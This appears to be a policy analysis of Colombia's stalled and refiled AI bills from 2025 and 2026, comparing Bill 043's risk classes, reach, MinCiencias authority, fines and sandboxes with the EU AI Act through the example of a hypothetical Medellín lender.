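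The elections account for some of that lost time. They clearly stopped the 2 June session, and they probably made members reluctant to take on a long, technical bill in the spring. But they cannot explain what happened on 9 June, when nearly the whole committee was in the building.

The best-supported explanation for what happened to bill 042 is competition with the government's own bill. Senator Gustavo Moreno told the committee that MinTIC kept asking it not to proceed because the ministry had its own bill. The list of those who stopped voting is consistent with his complaint. The senators had also lost track of the government's bill. Soledad Tamayo said the government had never refiled it, although her own committee had appointed a rapporteur for it nine months earlier.

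Rivalry explains less about the fate of Bill 043. Álex Flórez, who chaired the Senate committee, and Haiver Rincón, who chaired its House counterpart, both sponsored the bill, so a hostile chair did not keep it off the agenda. More likely, the sponsors lacked the votes, since they included only five of the thirteen senators on the committee. Echeverri called the science ministry's earlier proposal reductionist and was glad that it had failed, while Tamayo praised Bill 042 for promoting AI instead of starting from prohibitions. These comments suggest a disagreement about how much to regulate, but Bill 043 was never debated, so nobody can be sure how the vote would have gone.

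Even the supporters of Bill 042 disagreed about what it did. Moreno backed it because Colombia needed "red lines" for AI, while Echeverri, who spoke next, backed it because it did not try to regulate.

### Binding rules that came by other routes

Courts and agencies filled some of the gap. In December 2024 the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which administers the courts, issued rules on AI for the judicial branch. The Constitutional Court had called for guidance after a judge used ChatGPT in a ruling. Judges may use AI as support, but they must check its output, disclose relevant uses and make the decision themselves.

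In ruling T-067 of 2025, the Constitutional Court ordered access to the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 application, and treated algorithmic transparency as part of the right to public information. The state's supervisory bodies gave public bodies instructions on algorithmic transparency in Joint Directive 007 of 2025.

These rules do not bind the company in Bogotá. External Circular 002, issued by the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce in August 2024, comes closer because it applies the existing data protection law to AI. Among other things, a company that handles personal data must study the effects on privacy before it develops a system likely to put people at high risk. The circular would give the applicants some protection for their data, but no general right to have a person review the ranking.

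### The bills of July 2026

A new Congress took office on 20 July 2026, and the old proposals soon came back. Bill 138/2026 Senate, from Agudelo, Virgüez and others, has the same title as 042. Quintero and fellow sponsors filed 125/2026 Senate on AI and work. Its text, Centro Democrático's *Armonización de la inteligencia artificial para el trabajo* (2026), has much the same aim as bill 130 of 2023: the correct use of AI and stable jobs. Senator John Amaya's 065/2026 Senate is a general framework based on principles such as human oversight and data protection.

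The caucus of the Historic Pact, the party that governed until August, filed Bill 025/2026 House. It has the same title as the government's first filing in May 2025. The bill covers developers, providers and deployers and requires impact assessments, human oversight and monitoring for systems that may significantly affect rights. Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, objects that Colombia lacks the institutions and expertise to enforce rules of this kind.

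By 6 August the House committee had not appointed rapporteurs for Bill 025, and the three Senate bills had not yet gone to committee. At the end of that month, AI regulation was on the new government's agenda and before Congress, according to Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026).

Competing bills remain a problem. Amaya, Quintero and Guevara, whose party backs Bill 138, all sit on the Senate's Sixth Committee. Members of both chambers have formed another ad hoc commission, covering the whole digital agenda, because the previous Congress had scattered its efforts over so many technology bills. Its leaders want a common position on AI, with rules that are proportionate to risk and not automatically copied from foreign models. That will not make it easier to pass Bill 025, whose sponsors are now in opposition and whose party holds six of the twenty seats on the House committee.

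## How the government's 2025 bill would regulate AI, compared with the EU AI Act

Bill 043/2025 Senate lapsed without a debate, but the bill that the Historic Pact filed in July 2026 gives MinCiencias the same role as the earlier bill did. It also lets the ministry decide which uses of AI are high-risk.

Congress published the committee report on Bill 043 on 12 December 2025, in issue 2348 for the Senate (Gaceta del Congreso, 2025) and issue 2349 for the House (Gaceta del Congreso, *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate*, 2025). The cover letters are dated 4 and 3 December respectively, but the rules discussed here are the same in both printings. The report shows the 41 articles of the bill as filed alongside the 37 that the two rapporteurs recommended.

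### The four classes of risk

Article 5 of the bill classifies AI systems by their intended use, the setting in which they run, and how likely and severe their potential harm is. Its four classes closely follow the EU AI Act's risk tiers.

| Class in the bill | Rule | EU counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | No general use; research and pilots allowed under conditions | Prohibited practices | The bill's list is open and has fewer examples |
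| High risk | Checks before sale and use; impact assessment by the deployer | High risk | The bill does not list credit scoring; MinCiencias can add new areas |
| Specific transparency duties | People must learn that they face a chatbot or a deepfake | Transparency duties | The bill does not require machine-readable marks in AI-made content |
| Minimal or no risk | Voluntary codes of conduct | Minimal risk | Almost none |

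The bill classes an AI system as critical risk if developing or using it could substantially contradict fundamental rights, human dignity or the higher public interest. Its examples are systems that could cause serious harm by manipulating people subliminally or exploiting their vulnerabilities; harmful social scoring by public authorities; and live biometric identification by authorities in public spaces, unless a judge has authorised it for an urgent purpose. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight practices, including two that are not on the Colombian list: social scoring by private companies and the mass collection of facial images from the internet.

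The EU list is also closed, so only the EU's legislators can add a ban. The Colombian bill introduces its examples with "among others", and the national AI authority could revise the classification from time to time, so a company could not always tell from the law whether its product was illegal.

The bill would allow critical-risk systems in scientific research and in technical pilots of high public value. These projects would need independent ethical supervision, an impact assessment, strict controls and a legitimate purpose defined in advance. The EU AI Act also makes an exception for research, leaving systems built solely for scientific research outside its scope. The bill's exception for pilots goes further, because a pilot may well involve members of the public who did not choose to take part.

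The rapporteurs made the research exception less clear. In the bill as filed, operating a banned system was an infringement unless the operator had special authorisation for research. The rapporteurs removed this exception from the list of infringements but kept it in article 5. They also called the banned systems "unacceptable risk" in one of these provisions and "critical risk" in the other. A court would probably read the two together and not penalise an authorised researcher, but the law should not leave this to a court, because it can be used to close down a system.

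The bill lists eight high-risk areas: product safety, critical infrastructure, education, employment, public benefits, law enforcement, justice and democratic processes, and remote biometric identification. Hiring software would fall under employment. The EU AI Act's high-risk list also covers credit scoring, life and health insurance, and migration.

MinCiencias would list the high-risk uses in a reasoned administrative act, after public consultation, and keep the list up to date. The ministry could add new areas to the list. The European Commission can add uses to the EU list only within the existing areas, and the European Parliament or the Council can block the change.

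Arias Rivera makes a similar objection to the successor bill, 025/2026 House. Because the classification determines which duties apply, he wants Congress to set clear criteria and the ministry's decisions to be subject to effective review. He is right about the safeguards, but some flexibility would be useful. MinCiencias could add credit scoring to the classification within months, while Congress has tried for years without passing a general AI law.

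The bill has no separate class for general-purpose models and, unlike the EU AI Act, no separate rules for them. It would cover the makers of large language models, because it counts anyone who designs an AI "system or model" for the market as a developer. But article 5 classifies AI by intended use, which suits general-purpose models no better than the EU Act's risk tiers do.

The bill's closest provision is an article on intellectual property. Developers would need the rights holder's express consent, or another valid legal basis, to use protected works, and prior permission to use people's voices and images. Tracing training material would be voluntary, though the authority could make this compulsory in order to protect rights or the public interest.

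### Territorial reach

Article 2 covers anyone who takes part in any stage of an AI system's life, from design to use, if at least one of four links to Colombia exists:

- Someone develops, trains, deploys or uses the system in Colombia.
- The system has legal, economic, social or environmental effects on people or organisations there.
- It uses personal data, works or other information from people or organisations based there.
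- It depends on databases, platforms or other essential inputs supplied from Colombia.

The EU AI Act mainly applies to companies that sell in the EU, deployers based there, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. The Colombian bill's rule on data is much broader. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has almost certainly processed some Colombian newspaper articles, so its developer would fall under the bill even with no customers in Colombia.

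The bill also lacks the EU AI Act's exemptions for military systems and for private, non-professional use. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home would therefore legally be a "responsible party for AI". This person would have few duties or none, because duties depend on each person's role, but the definition is still too wide to be useful.

Colombia would find it harder to enforce its law abroad than to extend it there. The EU AI Act requires foreign companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU to appoint a representative there whom the authorities can contact and hold to account, but the Colombian bill has no such requirement.

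### MinCiencias as the national authority

Article 7 would make MinCiencias the National AI Authority. It could issue guidelines and technical standards, set extra requirements for high-risk and banned systems, and give binding opinions on a system's level of risk. It would have 24 months to write the technical rules for all four classes. It could also issue binding recommendations to correct violations, in coordination with inspection bodies.

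MinCiencias could not itself suspend or restrict an AI system. That power would stay with the authorities that already supervise each sector. Where a sector had no such authority, MinCiencias could offer guidance and carry out evaluations, but the bill does not clearly allow it to impose fines. European market surveillance authorities, by contrast, can have a product withdrawn and can demand a provider's documentation, training data and, under certain conditions, source code.

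The EU AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias. Colombia's bill would make MinCiencias, the science ministry, the AI authority, although it also funds research and promotes the adoption of AI. Article 7 of the bill would also require the ministry to promote innovation and growth. Many regulators balance competing aims, but a ministry that has just funded an AI project is badly placed to judge its risks.

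The ministry would also chair a coordinating committee of seven government bodies and six representatives of universities, business and civil society. The committee would meet at least twice a year and could only make recommendations. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, the data protection authority, would have no seat on it. The bill would write into law the expert council planned in CONPES 4144. The rapporteurs made membership of the council unpaid.

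### Fines and other penalties

Companies that broke the rules would face fines of up to 3,000 monthly minimum wages, one and a half times the maximum under the data protection law. At the 2025 minimum wage of 1,423,500 pesos, this is about 4,270 million pesos, or a little over one million US dollars. The authorities could impose fines repeatedly while the violation continued. They could also suspend activities for up to 24 months, or close a system and block access to it in Colombia if the risks were serious, deliberate or irreversible.

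The EU AI Act's maximum fine for breaches of the high-risk duties is 15 million euros, more than fifteen times the maximum in the Colombian bill. For a large company, the European limit is 3% of turnover if that is more. A company with a turnover of 100 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 3 billion euros under the Act, while a single fine under the Colombian bill would be at most about 0.001% of its turnover.

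For small companies, the maximum fine would be higher under the Colombian bill than under the EU Act, which applies the lower of its two limits to them. A firm with a yearly turnover of 8,000 million pesos (about two million dollars) could be fined at most 240 million pesos under the EU's 3% limit, but more than half its turnover under the Colombian bill.

Authorities would rarely go that far. The bill calls for proportionate penalties and, except in serious cases, for guidance and warnings before any fine. Authorities would also consider how much a company benefited from the violation, but the bill does not list company size as a criterion.

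### A small lender and a closed model

Suppose a small lender in Medellín, with the same turnover of 8,000 million pesos, scores loan applicants with a foreign company's model. The lender sends the company each applicant's data and receives a score. The company does not disclose how the model works or what data it used for training.

If the lender were in Spain, the EU AI Act would treat the scoring as high-risk. It is uncertain whether the Colombian bill would. Credit is not among the bill's eight listed areas, but the list is open, and scoring could also meet the general definition, which covers systems with a high risk of harming fundamental rights. If MinCiencias left credit scoring out of the high-risk category, the lender would not have to carry out an impact assessment. An applicant might not learn that AI was involved, because the notice rule covers systems that interact directly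 with people, and this one works in the background.

If MinCiencias added credit scoring to the list, the two regimes would divide the work as follows.

| Task | EU AI Act | Colombian bill |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model | The foreign company | Probably the foreign company, under rules still to be written |
| Examine the training data | The foreign company | The lender, in its impact assessment; the developer answers for reducing bias |
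| Assess the effects on applicants | The lender | The lender |
| Explain a rejection on request | The lender | No clear duty for a private lender |
| Pay fines | Each party for its own duties | Each party for its own duties |

The lender's main task comes from article 6, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to assess each system's impact before use, repeat the assessment after any substantial change, and review it at least once a year. The assessment must describe the system and its purpose, the risks, including discrimination, and the measures against them. It must also analyse the quality and representativeness of the data, the system's accuracy and transparency, and the arrangements for human oversight.

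The lender could do a fair amount of this. It could assign an employee to review rejections, compare approval rates for men and women, and check whether people with high scores repay their loans. It could not tell whether the training data represented rural Colombians if the foreign company refused to describe the data. It also could not find out how many rejected applicants would have repaid, because it never lent them any money.

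The European assessment is better suited to what a deployer knows. The lender would describe how it uses the system, whom this affects, what could go wrong, and who would step in if it did. The foreign company would have to check the training data and the model's accuracy before selling it, and give the lender instructions that include the known risks. The Colombian bill makes developers responsible for transparency about a system's "capabilities and limitations" but does not specify which documents their customers should receive.

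A rejected loan applicant who suffered a loss would probably seek compensation from the lender first. The bill defines civil liability as the duty to repair harm from the improper or negligent use of AI, which fits the lender that uses the model better than the developer that built it. The definition would not prevent a claim against the developer under general law, but suing a developer abroad is expensive.

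### What the rapporteurs changed

The rapporteurs did not change the articles on scope, risk classes, impact assessment and the national authority. Many of their other changes were minor or made duties to promote AI optional to satisfy the Ministry of Finance. They also removed a requirement that the government propose new AI crimes.

One of the more significant changes concerned regulatory sandboxes. The original bill allowed companies to test high-risk systems in one, and the rapporteurs made this compulsory. In the EU, it is voluntary. The law would have taken effect at once and applied to systems already in use, but the government would have had two years to set up the sandboxes. The Medellín lender could therefore have been required to test its scoring before a sandbox was available.

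The rapporteurs also deleted the article that named the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce as a supervisor of AI within its existing powers. This removed a contradiction, since that article called the ministry's opinions non-binding while article 7 made some of them binding. But it also left the bill without a named authority to fine the companies. The deletion may have been careless, because the introduction to the committee report still describes the Superintendence as the supervisor.

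The Multi-actor Working Group had already discussed the bill at its eleventh session, held online on 29 October 2025. According to Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor's *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026), more than 200 people registered, 135 were connected at the start, and 35 stayed to the end. Participants split into eight groups, seven on chapters of the bill and one on matters it did not cover. Nobody signed up for the chapter on definitions. Each group talked for about an hour and a half, then presented its proposals in five minutes.

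Participants could also send in documents or enter proposals in an online form, which received 17 entries. In March 2026 the coordinators took further comments, including some from the banking association Asobancaria. The coordinators' submission marks each proposal as a group consensus or an individual view. It is a useful collection of informed suggestions, but "consensus" means agreement within one small group of people who chose to attend.

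The proposals cover a hybrid regulatory model, the need for a statutory law, and election protection, which CONPES 4144 does not address. Participants disagreed about quotas for human participation at work. They worked from the bill as filed because the committee report came out six weeks after the session. The coordinators added a comparison with the rapporteurs' text and found some agreement but significant differences.

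### The objection that Colombia is copying Europe

Arias Rivera published his case against copying the EU AI Act in August 2026. He wrote about Bill 025, but much of his argument applies to Bill 043 as well. It runs roughly like this:

1. The European rules depend on authorities with enough experts, money and power to enforce them.
2. Colombia lacks this capacity.
3. The Colombian rules place duties on deployers who cannot inspect the foreign models they use.
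4. The law would therefore burden small local companies and do little to restrain the companies that build the most powerful systems.

In their report, the rapporteurs, one of whom had sponsored the bill with the ministers, argued that it concentrates on harmful uses and leaves low-risk AI free to grow. They said that giving MinCiencias the technical lead would make up for uneven capacity elsewhere in the state, and that sandboxes would let officials learn while they regulate. They also denied that the bill copied foreign models, although they wrote in the same report that its risk classes adopt the standards of the EU AI Act.

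The EU's capacity to apply its own rules is weaker than the objection implies. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and the Commission itself proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. This does little to help the case for the Colombian bill, because a ministry with no experience of inspecting companies will probably struggle more than these richer states.

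Colombia's Superintendence of Industry and Commerce already has some of the necessary experience, so the weakness of the proposed system is partly a choice by the bill's drafters and rapporteurs. Funding is a harder problem to solve. The bill makes all spending depend on the available budget and suggests international cooperation and partnerships with companies as further sources. It creates no dedicated fund for supervision, and MinCiencias faced a deep budget cut in 2026.

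The bill partly addresses the burden on deployers. Article 5 ties each party's duties to its role and its ability to control the risk, which is very close to what Arias Rivera asks for. The lender in Medellín could rely on this to argue that it need not analyse data it has never seen. But article 6 lists the contents of the assessment without this exception, so a cautious lender might stop using the model.

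Article 2 of Bill 043 would cover almost all foreign providers, whereas Arias Rivera criticises Bill 025 for lacking a clear reach over them. Bill 043 would still be hard to enforce against large foreign companies, because the fines are too low to worry them and the authorities would have nobody local to deal with. Blocking a system would put more pressure on its developer than a fine, but it would also take the tool away from every Colombian customer.

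The objection is therefore strongest on enforcement and on the duties of small deployers. Arias Rivera still wants Colombia to adopt the European model's risk-based approach and its clearer division of work between providers and deployers. For the lender, the most useful addition to the bill would be the European rule requiring providers to give customers the information they need to use a high-risk system properly.
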